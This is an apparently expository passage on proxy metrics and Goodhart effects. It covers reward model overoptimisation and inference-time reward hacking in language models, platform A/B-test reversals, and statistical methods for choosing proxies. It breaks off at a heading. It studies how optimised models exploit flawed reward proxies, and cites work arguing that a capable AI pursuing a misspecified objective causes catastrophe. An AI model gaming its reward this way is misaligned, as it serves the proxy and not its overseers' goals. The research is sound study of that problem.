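In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. To optimise a language model's answers for the proxy score, they used either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement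 learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts the model to raise that score.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

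Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is the damage from going further. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the policy is worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β.

They think the decline happens mainly because the optimised answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

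### Linked across users, opposed across arms

A proxy can also fail well inside the range of the log. For a reward r and an outcome Y recorded for individual users, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(r,Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(r,Y\mid a)\big]+\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid a],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a]\big)$$

The first term compares users who received the same arm, and the second compares the averages of the arms. An operator choosing an arm for everyone needs the second term. In the headline example, with each headline shown to half the users, the first term is +0.05 because heavy readers both click and return more. The second is −0.00125 because clickbait raises clicks but lowers returns. The sum is positive, so a proxy that picks the wrong headline would pass a check across users. An operator can test for this form of the surrogate paradox.

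Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of correlation in a simulation with five arms, whose true average outcomes ran from 0.10 to 0.30 in equal steps. Their proxy was the outcome plus noise and a bonus for each arm, which was largest for the worst arm. The rank correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across the arms' averages. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst arm, whose average outcome was 50% below that of random choice and 67% below that of the best arm.

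In a control simulation, the bonuses favoured the better arms. The user-level correlation was almost the same, at +0.80, but the arm-level correlation was +1.0 and the policy found the best arm. With the harmful bonuses and 3, 10 or 20 arms, the arm-level correlation stayed between −1.0 and −0.84, and the outcome was again 50% below random. Lee and colleagues built the conflict into these data, so the simulation shows that the arm-level check can detect it, but not how often it occurs.

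In their next experiment, Lee and colleagues produced the conflict with an ordinary modelling choice, class weighting. They used a public dataset of forest plots, where the task is to name each plot's type of tree cover. The seven types are the arms, the outcome is whether the answer is correct, and the proxy is a classifier's confidence in the answer. Developers often give rare classes extra weight in training so that the classifier doesn't ignore them. Here, each class was weighted by one over its share of the data, raised to a power γ. A larger γ makes the classifier favour rare types, which are usually the wrong answer.

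| γ | Accuracy relative to the best fixed arm | Arm-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | +1.0 |
| 2 | −27% | +0.21 |
| 4 | −83% | −0.82 |

The best fixed arm here is always naming the most common type. At γ = 2, the policy already did worse than this rule, but the user-level correlation was still +0.32. At γ = 3, the user-level correlation was +0.05 and the arm-level correlation had fallen to −0.14.

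Lee and colleagues present this as a success for the arm-level check, but that check was also positive at γ = 2. Arm averages can't show whether a policy that chooses separately for each plot is choosing the right arms. A clearly negative arm-level correlation is a good reason to reject a proxy, but a positive one is much weaker evidence for it. Lee and colleagues likewise treat a pass only as permission for a live test.

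They found a similar conflict in Thumbtack's push notifications. The company randomly sent users one of about five messages and used a same-day signal as the reward. Users with a higher signal were more likely to convert within 30 days, but across messages the correlation was about −0.8, so the messages with the best same-day results tended to convert worst. With so few messages, the confidence interval was wide. If the two rankings of five messages were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would still occur once in 15 times. The correlation also changed sign when the researchers measured the signal over a longer window. They call the case an anecdote but still recommend dropping the same-day reward.

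A later deployment, which sent five messages at random to a tenth of the traffic, gave some further support. A one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. However, the 25-day results were nearly tied, so that ranking is uncertain too, and the deployment had no detectable effect on the company's main business result. Lee and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would randomly assign some users to a system trained on the naive reward and others to one trained on the better reward.

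### Repeated updates

A proxy that works for the first update may stop working by the fifth. Suppose that Y and B each have a standard deviation of 2 across the first set of candidates, with a correlation of −0.6. The slope is then (4 − 2.4) / 3.2 = +0.5, so a policy two standard deviations above average on P has an expected Y 1.8 above average. After a few rounds, the operator has made the obvious improvements, and the remaining candidates differ less in quality. If the standard deviation of Y drops to 1 and nothing else changes, the numbers match the earlier example, and a policy chosen by the same rule has an expected Y 0.25 below average.

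Refitting the proxy on new data may not help. Suppose the news site switches entirely to clickbait and refits its index on the next month's log. Among users who click, 70% return, compared with 50% of those who don't. The new index therefore gives a click a weight of 0.20, almost the same as the old 0.208, and predicts another gain of 0.02 for any headline that adds another 0.10 clicks. But the overall return rate has fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. The site could see this by comparing the two months, but it might attribute the drop to the season or a competitor.

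New data are more useful when they contain judgements of the outcome itself. Gao and colleagues extended their RL formula to k rounds, with a new proxy trained on fresh gold labels each time:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Four rounds instead of one would add 1.39βd to the gold reward. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds in simulation, again with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation diminished as the proxy improved but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In a deployed system, the new labels are often more clicks or thumbs-up, which carry the same bias as the old ones.

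### When theory predicts harm and when only diminishing returns

If B is normally distributed and independent of Y, the slope in the first formula becomes var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(B)). This is always positive, so stronger selection keeps improving the outcome, though by less than it raises the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, and concluded that independent normal noise couldn't be the whole explanation.

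The result changes if B has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if B is independent of Y and has sufficiently heavier tails, the expected Y of policies above a threshold on P returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score then almost always comes from an extreme error. The paper also proves that a penalty on KL divergence may not prevent this, since a policy can get an enormous proxy reward from rare extreme cases while staying close to the original policy. The two reward models it examined appeared to have light tails, but the paper acknowledges that the independence assumption behind its more optimistic results probably fails in practice.

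Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out more cases for outcomes that have an upper and a lower limit. Together with the slope formula, their results give the following predictions:

| Behaviour of the bias B | Expected Y as selection on P gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Same for every candidate | Rises as it would if we selected on Y |
| Normal, independent of Y | Keeps rising, but by less than P |
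| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of Y | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of Y | Can rise at first, but returns to the average |
| Jointly normal with Y, cov(Y, B) below −var(Y) | Falls from the start |
| Normal, with the widest spread at low Y | Can end below the average |

The covariance condition doesn't reveal the case in the last row. Suppose half the candidates are good, with Y = 1 and an error B that has a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with Y = −1 and an error that has a standard deviation of 2. The average error is zero in both groups, so cov(Y, B) is zero, and the correlation between the proxy P and Y is +0.53. Among candidates with a proxy value of 2, 79% are good. Among those with a proxy value of 5, 94% are bad, because reaching 5 takes an error of three standard deviations for a bad candidate and four for a good one. Mild selection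 on this proxy therefore improves the real outcome, but strong selection makes it worse.

Dependence between B and Y can also make heavy tails much more dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the largest errors occur where the outcome is worst, so selection on the proxy drives the outcome to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion: over-optimisation favours the goal values at which the error has the thickest tail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. In the paper's model, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes.

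For best-of-n sampling, everything depends on one curve. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true reward of the selected answer is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

With n = 64, almost half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, so a proxy can rank typical answers well and still select bad ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible results of stronger selection: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q, so a proxy whose Q never falls is safe at every n.

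They then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of proxy scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs was highest with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. For three other models, selecting by proxy score lowered the share of correct programs with two or more candidates, and the loss at 32 ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. Harm was rare in this test, but 32 answers per question can't rule out a fall with more candidates, because a defect in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1,000.

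More preference data allow more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000, and the curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Under the formula, this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Even that gain depends on the comparisons reflecting the target outcome, with random errors at most.

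## How often do short-term and long-term effects disagree in practice?

Simulations show that a proxy can mislead, but measuring how often this happens on real platforms requires experiments that ran long enough to compare early and later results. Most effects in such experiments keep the same direction. The known exceptions mostly involve changes that affect content quality or extract more money from users, which are also the changes that most easily produce a quick gain.

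Short-term and long-term results can disagree because the effect on a single metric reverses over time, for example when time spent on a site rises in the first month but falls below the control group's in the second year. They can also disagree because the operator measures something other than the outcome it wants, for example when searches go up while visits go down. Most of the evidence that short-term and long-term results agree comes from comparing a metric with its own later value, so it is less informative about proxies that differ from the target outcome.

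### Most effects keep their direction

At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, most participants did not consider reversals of sign a common problem. They thought the public literature overstates how common reversals are because they are more interesting to read about. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, drew on thousands of tests at Microsoft. They could not find one in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change or tired of it. More often, a significant effect grew in the same direction.

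Teams often mistake noise for a reversal. In a 21-day test of a change that has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% margin of error for the full test. If the estimate starts at −0.6%, it will drift back towards zero as data accumulate, and a team may conclude that users are coming to like the feature. Kohavi and colleagues show this pattern in a graph from a test in which both groups saw the same site.

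The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment in which notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased daily viewers, and the effect kept growing during a test of more than four months. Participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed on how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

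Effects on retention are especially slow to appear. The participants reported that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches only 28% of that size by day 14 and 77% by day 63.

A slow loss can eventually outweigh a quick gain. Suppose a site sends more notifications, which raises daily visits by 1% at once, but some users get annoyed and gradually drift away, which costs 1.5% of visits in the end. If half of that loss arrives in the first 30 days, the effect after t days, in per cent, is

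$$\Delta(t)=1-1.5\,\big(1-2^{-t/30}\big)$$

The effect is +0.6% on day 14, reaches zero around day 48 and ends at −0.5%. A two-week test would approve the change.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

The largest published comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), covers 1,098 arms from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The short-term signal was an autosurrogate, which is the short-run version of the target outcome. A linear model used each member's outcome on the first 14 days to predict the daily average over 63 days. The researchers then checked whether each arm's predicted effect led to the same conclusion as its measured 63-day effect, with each effect classed as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.

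Conclusions based on the 14-day prediction agreed with those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Suppose Netflix launches every arm with a significantly positive effect. Of the arms it would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% were also significantly positive at 63 days (the precision), and none were significantly negative. These launches would have included 65% of the arms that were significantly positive at 63 days (the recall).

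Two-week tests miss a third of the good changes, but they let Netflix run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches, while the shorter cycle could increase its testing capacity by up to 300%. They conclude that the faster cycle is probably worth the missed launches.

About 79% of the arms had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that declared every arm ineffective would have agreed with the long test 79% of the time, compared with 95% for the prediction. The 95% figure must be approximate, because the prediction found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 7.5% of them.

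The absence of harmful launches is more useful evidence, though the sample is small. The prediction was significant for about 148 arms, so using it would have led to at most that many launches. Zero harmful launches out of 148 is still compatible with a true rate of 2%, which would mean 20 harmful launches a year for a platform that launches 1,000 changes in that time.

"Long-term" also means only 63 days here, and the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it. In the notification example, the average effect is +0.8% over the first 14 days and +0.3% over all 63. Both averages favour a launch, although the daily effect turned negative two weeks before the 63-day test ended. The Netflix results are therefore good evidence that a two-week test of this kind can replace a two-month one, but they provide little evidence about effects that take a year to develop.

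### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Participants in the workshop said reversals are more likely in three areas. The first is any change to how a platform treats content quality or relevance. The second is "hyper-monetisation" in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing at companies like Airbnb, where the best price for a night depends on how many days away it is, and a short test can get the direction of the effect wrong.

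Content quality has the best-known cases. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected two of them from leaked documents and books, and Sigerson and colleagues add the case of Facebook's notifications:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms from the ranking of some users' feeds | Most activity metrics up after one month, impressions by about 0.4% | Overall activity down after two years |
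| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

Facebook randomly chose the users in its test and kept them on the reduced ranking formula as a long-run holdout, a group that a company keeps on a different version for months or years. The terms that mattered most demote clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, an analyst who looked only at activity would have recommended removing these terms for everyone.

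In the other two cases, a short test would have ruled out a change that later proved beneficial. YouTube's watch time stayed lower for at least three weeks, which is longer than most A/B tests run.

Each of the three is a reversal in a single metric, so an autosurrogate would have failed as well. They are also poorly documented. The two-year result at Facebook comes from a journalist's 2023 book and the YouTube result from an executive quoted in a 2017 book, and the summaries give neither margins of error nor the size of the later effects. They are credible as examples, but an analyst can't use them to estimate how large a typical reversal is.

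YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that people were likely to click. In 2012 YouTube began to take watch time into account, and it says views immediately dropped by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that retention rose in the long term. An offline evaluation with clicks as the reward would have scored the new policy far below the old one.

### Worse search results, more searches

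Kohavi and colleagues found no reversals from novelty, but they do describe a clear failure of a proxy. A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads, which were now better than the results.

Query share and revenue per search were two of Bing's main long-term goals. To see why the test results pointed the wrong way, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

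$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

Bad search results raise the last factor immediately, but they should lower the first two only after people have had time to lose patience. The team therefore recommended sessions per user as the key metric for Bing's experiments.

The bug was too brief to show the eventual loss, but Microsoft also ran an experiment that deliberately made search results worse. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, randomly split 2.2 million users into two roughly equal groups. For 47 days in early 2011, one group got results from an older ranking algorithm that scored about 3 points lower on a standard measure of relevance.

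In an experiment that gave one group of users worse search results, the number of different queries per session rose from 3.57 to 3.66 on the first day, a statistically significant increase. Sessions per user also rose for three days, though not significantly, and then began to fall. The decline took almost two weeks to become significant. Over the whole experiment, users with worse results used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days.

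This average is small because most people look only at the top three results, which often stayed the same. Song and colleagues identified roughly 450 queries for which the old algorithm's top results were much worse. They followed about 5,000 users in each group who first made such a query after the third week. Those who got the bad results had about 5% fewer sessions over the next few days, and the gap later reached 20%. Many kept returning for easy searches, such as the name of a website they already knew, and the share of these searches rose from 42% to 52%.

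The number of queries was the wrong proxy from the first day, and extrapolating it would not have helped. The loss was detectable in sessions per user within two weeks, but only barely, even with more than a million users per group. A smaller test of ordinary length could easily have missed it.

Such damage can outlast its cause. Kohavi and colleagues describe another bug that gave Bing users a very bad experience. Three months after the bug, the affected groups still had not returned to their previous level of use.

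### More ads

Each additional ad can earn money immediately, while users react slowly. Google's search team studied "ads blindness", the tendency of users to stop clicking on ads after seeing too many bad ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate this learned behaviour from the immediate effect of changing the ads.

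One way to measure a long-term effect is to show two groups of users different ads for months and then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. This works well, but the result is available only after the experiment ends.

The other solution measures the learning as it happens. One group of users always gets the new ads. Each day, the team also draws a fresh random sample of users who normally get the old ads and shows them the new ones for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, so a difference in clicks reflects the ads they saw before.

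The studies usually ran for about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Based partly on this work, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test might well have supported showing more ads.

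*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a longer experiment at Pandora, an online radio service, with almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned them to one of nine advertising schedules, with three, four or six breaks per hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break, or to a larger control group on the usual schedule. The heaviest schedule was meant to have four times as many ads as the lightest, but it had only 84% more in practice because advertisers did not fill every slot and the experiment covered only the mobile app.

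In the final month, people on the heaviest ad schedule listened 2.9% less than the control group, and those on the lightest listened 1.8% more. The direction of the effect was the same throughout, but its size kept growing for 12 to 15 months. A 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2% early on and by 0.7% at the end.

An error of this size can change a decision even if the sign is right. If Pandora were willing to give up 0.5% of listening for 10% more ads, it would approve the increase after a month, but the loss after a year would exceed that limit. How long to wait also depends on the outcome being measured. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

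The experiment's random assignment mattered as much as its duration. When Goli and colleagues analysed the same listeners with methods that ignore this assignment, more ads appeared to reduce subscriptions to the ad-free version. The randomised comparison showed that more ads increased subscriptions, as one would expect if people subscribe to avoid ads.

### Coming back and being satisfied

Engagement is often a reasonable proxy for retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spend less time on the platform and return less often than users whose feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. When Facebook and Instagram tried such feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ordinary feeds in these tests also used quality scores,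 so the difference isn't due to engagement ranking alone.

But people may return to a feed without liking what it shows them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to judge tweets from their own feeds. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

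Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

This survey shows that whether a proxy works can depend on the operator's goal. Engagement may be a good proxy for whether people return, but not for whether they see the political posts they would choose for themselves. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that satisfaction falls in the long run.

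### Why nobody knows the true rate

Normal testing practice hides reversals in both directions. Teams usually stop testing a change that does badly, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend doing so after a couple of weeks of significantly negative results. This is sensible advice for most changes, but a team that followed it could have dropped YouTube's demotion of trashy videos. If a change does well, the company launches it to everyone, which leaves no control group to reveal a later decline. Microsoft's failure to find a reversal is therefore good evidence about what happens during a test, but much weaker evidence about what happens after a launch.

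Long experiments are an unusual sample. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and that companies reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Because platforms stop obviously bad treatments especially early, there is less evidence on how negative effects develop than on how positive ones do. Staff may also keep a test running because of something they know that the metrics don't capture. The Netflix comparison has a similar limit because it only includes tests that lasted at least 63 days.

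Publication probably distorts the picture in the other direction, toward reversals, as the workshop's participants suspected. Companies have little reason to write about a test whose result stayed the same, and the same few reversals are cited repeatedly. Sigerson and colleagues take the Facebook holdout and the YouTube demotion from Cunningham and colleagues, and the two reports share four authors, so the second report doesn't independently confirm these cases. The workshop lists the lack of systematic public evidence as an open problem.

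The evidence favours the participants' view that reversals are rare for routine changes judged on an early version of the target outcome. The known failures among changes that trade quality for attention are serious enough that a two-week gain isn't sufficient evidence for adopting one, although nobody has published how many such changes turned out fine.

The rate of disagreement also depends on how changes are proposed. The tests at Netflix and Microsoft mostly evaluated ideas that engineers had reason to think were improvements. An automated search for the policy with the most clicks doesn't screen candidates this way, so the short-term gains it finds are likely to reverse in the long term more often than the gains in those tests.

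## How can a proxy be chosen from past experiments?

A company that has run hundreds of experiments can check which short-term signals moved with the target outcome. Each experiment gives one data point, made up of a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the target outcome. If the changes that raised clicks most also raised return visits most, clicks may be a good proxy for judging the next change.

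Often the autosurrogate, the short-run version of the outcome, is good enough. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that it is hard to improve on. But some outcomes have no obvious short-run version. A two-week test can't measure how many people use a site each month, and few users book a holiday in any given two weeks. For outcomes like these, the company has to find other signals and decide how to weight them.

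### Why platforms prefer experiments

A surrogate index learned from observational data is based on differences between users. In the headline example, the index assigned 0.208 return visits to each click because heavy readers both click and return more. A regression across experiments uses the effects of changes instead. Random assignment puts similar shares of heavy readers in each experiment's treatment and control groups, so reader type can't make a change look good except by chance.

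The workshop's participants broadly agreed that platforms should learn proxies from experiments whenever they can. Two organisations had indices built from observational data that mostly led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome, but such comparisons often have too little data to reveal a serious bias.

An index with ten signals needs at least ten long experiments, and many more for a precise estimate. The experiments should also resemble the ones teams will use the proxy to evaluate. Few platforms have such a collection. Teams tend to stop a test early if its effect is very large, so a new change may have a much larger short-term effect than any change they have followed for months.

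Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that if every change affects the target outcome only through the measured signals, the slope of such a regression gives the value of each signal and predicts the effect of a new change. If changes also affect the outcome directly, the slope still measures the part of the effect that passes through the signals, provided the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the signals. Clickbait breaks this condition, because the headlines that attract the most clicks probably also do the most damage. A slope learned from headline tests may predict the next headline test well without measuring the value of a click in general.

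### Correlated measurement error

Each experiment only estimates the two effects. If chance puts a few extra heavy readers in the treatment group, that group will have more clicks and more returns even if the change did nothing. The two estimates come from the same users, so their errors are correlated.

Write s and y for the true effects of a change on the proxy and the target outcome, and ŝ and ŷ for their estimates. With n users in each group, the covariance across experiments is

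$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat s,\hat y)=\mathrm{cov}(s,y)+\frac{2\omega}{n}$$

where ω is the covariance between the proxy and the target outcome across users. Only the first term tells us whether changes that improve the proxy also improve the outcome.

Placebo experiments isolate the second term. An analyst takes the users from a real experiment, randomly reshuffles the labels for who got the new version, and estimates the "effects" again. Every true effect is now zero, but a regression across many placebo experiments still shows a clear relationship. On the news site, its slope would be 0.208, the same confounded value of a click that the experiments were supposed to replace.

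Real experiments combine the two terms. Suppose the site has run many headline tests with 10,000 users per group. The true effects on the click rate have a standard deviation of 0.002, and each extra click costs half a return visit, as in the original example. In millionths, the figures are:

| | Variance of click effects | Covariance of click and return effects | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 4 | −2 | −0.50 |
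| Noise | 48 | +10 | +0.21 |
| Estimated effects | 52 | +8 | +0.15 |

The site would conclude from a regression on the estimated effects that clicks are good for returns. Running more tests of this size would only make the wrong slope more precise. With larger tests, the sign becomes correct above 50,000 users per group, and the slope is −0.42 with a million.

The problem can be large in practice. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 tests of a large recommendation system and found many proxies whose errors had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome. In their deliberately exaggerated simulation, the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the estimated effects have a correlation of 0.53.

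### Removing the shared noise

One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on returns in the other. The halves contain different people, so their errors are independent, and the covariance between the two estimates across experiments averages −2, the true value. The covariance between the click estimates from the two halves likewise averages 4, the true variance of the click effects, so the slope is −2/4 = −0.50.

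Each half has fewer users, so the estimates are noisier. Bibaut and colleagues reduce this noise with a jackknife, which pairs each user's data with an effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment.

Another solution is to estimate the noise terms and subtract them. In the example, this gives 8 − 10 = −2 and 52 − 48 = 4, and −2/4 is again −0.50. The noise terms are easy to estimate accurately because they depend on how the metrics vary across users, and a platform has data on millions of users. The simplest version proposed by Bibaut and colleagues assumes that this variation is the same in every experiment.

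Tripuraneni and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which describes the data in two layers. The true effects of each change come from a normal distribution with an unknown covariance matrix Λ, and the estimates scatter around them with a noise matrix Ξ that the analyst computes for each experiment:

$$\begin{pmatrix}y_k\\ s_k\end{pmatrix}\sim N(\mu,\Lambda),\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\hat y_k\\ \hat s_k\end{pmatrix}\sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}y_k\\ s_k\end{pmatrix},\,\Xi_k\right)$$

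Fitting the model separates Λ from the noise and gives more weight to precise experiments. It relies on the assumption that past and future changes all come from the same distribution.

Some teams restrict the regression to the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters less. The slope then depends on a few unusual changes and may not hold for ordinary ones.

### Sensitivity and alignment

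A proxy can be closely aligned with the target outcome but too noisy to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect, which the team will see, and the true effect on the target outcome:

$$\mathrm{corr}(y,\hat s)=\frac{\mathrm{corr}(y,s)}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\text{noise variance of }\hat s}{\mathrm{var}(s)}}}$$

The numerator measures alignment. The denominator is close to 1 when the proxy is sensitive, meaning that its true effects are large compared with the noise. It increases as the noise increases.

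The noise variance shrinks as the experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that with a million users, clicks have an alignment of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.2, while first-week return visits have an alignment of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8. Clicks are the better proxy, with a quality of 0.46 against 0.30. With ten million users, both noise ratios are ten times smaller, and return visits are the better proxy, with a quality of 0.67 against 0.50.

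A team can also combine several proxies. The best weights solve the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio with the highest return for its risk, and two proxies that carry the same information won't both get a large weight. Tripuraneni and colleagues built such a composite from three metrics, adjusted its weights to the size of each test, and evaluated it on tests they had left out of the fitting:

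| | Share of tests with a significant effect | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Composite | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The agreement score counts the tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome were both significant in the same direction, subtracts those in which they were significant in opposite directions, and rescales the result. The score uses the noisy estimate of the long-term outcome, so noise shared with the proxy's estimate may inflate it.

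The composite scored highest on agreement and quality, but its quality of 0.30 is still low. Under the normal model with average effects of zero, the proxy's estimate has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π, or about 60%. Most of the errors occur when the long-term effect is small, so they do less harm than this figure suggests.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments at Google. More sensitive metrics, meaning those that showed significant effects more often, tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome. The short-run version of that outcome was the most correlated and the least sensitive. Its high correlation may be partly due to shared noise, which Zito and colleagues acknowledge they can't easily separate from real effects. By combining metrics, they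 found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the long-term outcome and consistently moved in the same direction as it.

### Blending the proxy with the target outcome

Sometimes a test does measure the target outcome, but too noisily to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding such tests on a weighted average of the proxy and the target outcome. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

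$$\left(\Sigma+(1+z^2)\,\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, Ω is the covariance matrix of the metrics across users, z is the threshold for statistical significance, and Γ contains the covariance between each metric's true effects and the true effects on the target outcome. As n grows, the noise term approaches zero and all the weight shifts to the target outcome.

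Chou applied the formula to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, with clicks as the proxy and a measure of plays as the target. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. The best blend was all clicks below two million users per arm, 52% clicks and 48% plays at five million, and about 90% plays at 25 million. Chou estimates that the blend beats either metric alone at every arm size in the data.

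Relying on the proxy alone is riskier in larger tests because they detect more of the small effects on the proxy that are unrelated to the target outcome. When Chou simulated changes with no true effect on the target outcome, a rule based on that outcome approved 5% of them at any sample size. A rule based only on the proxy approved more, and its error rate rose with sample size unless the proxy and the target outcome were perfectly aligned.

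### A reliability score and its test

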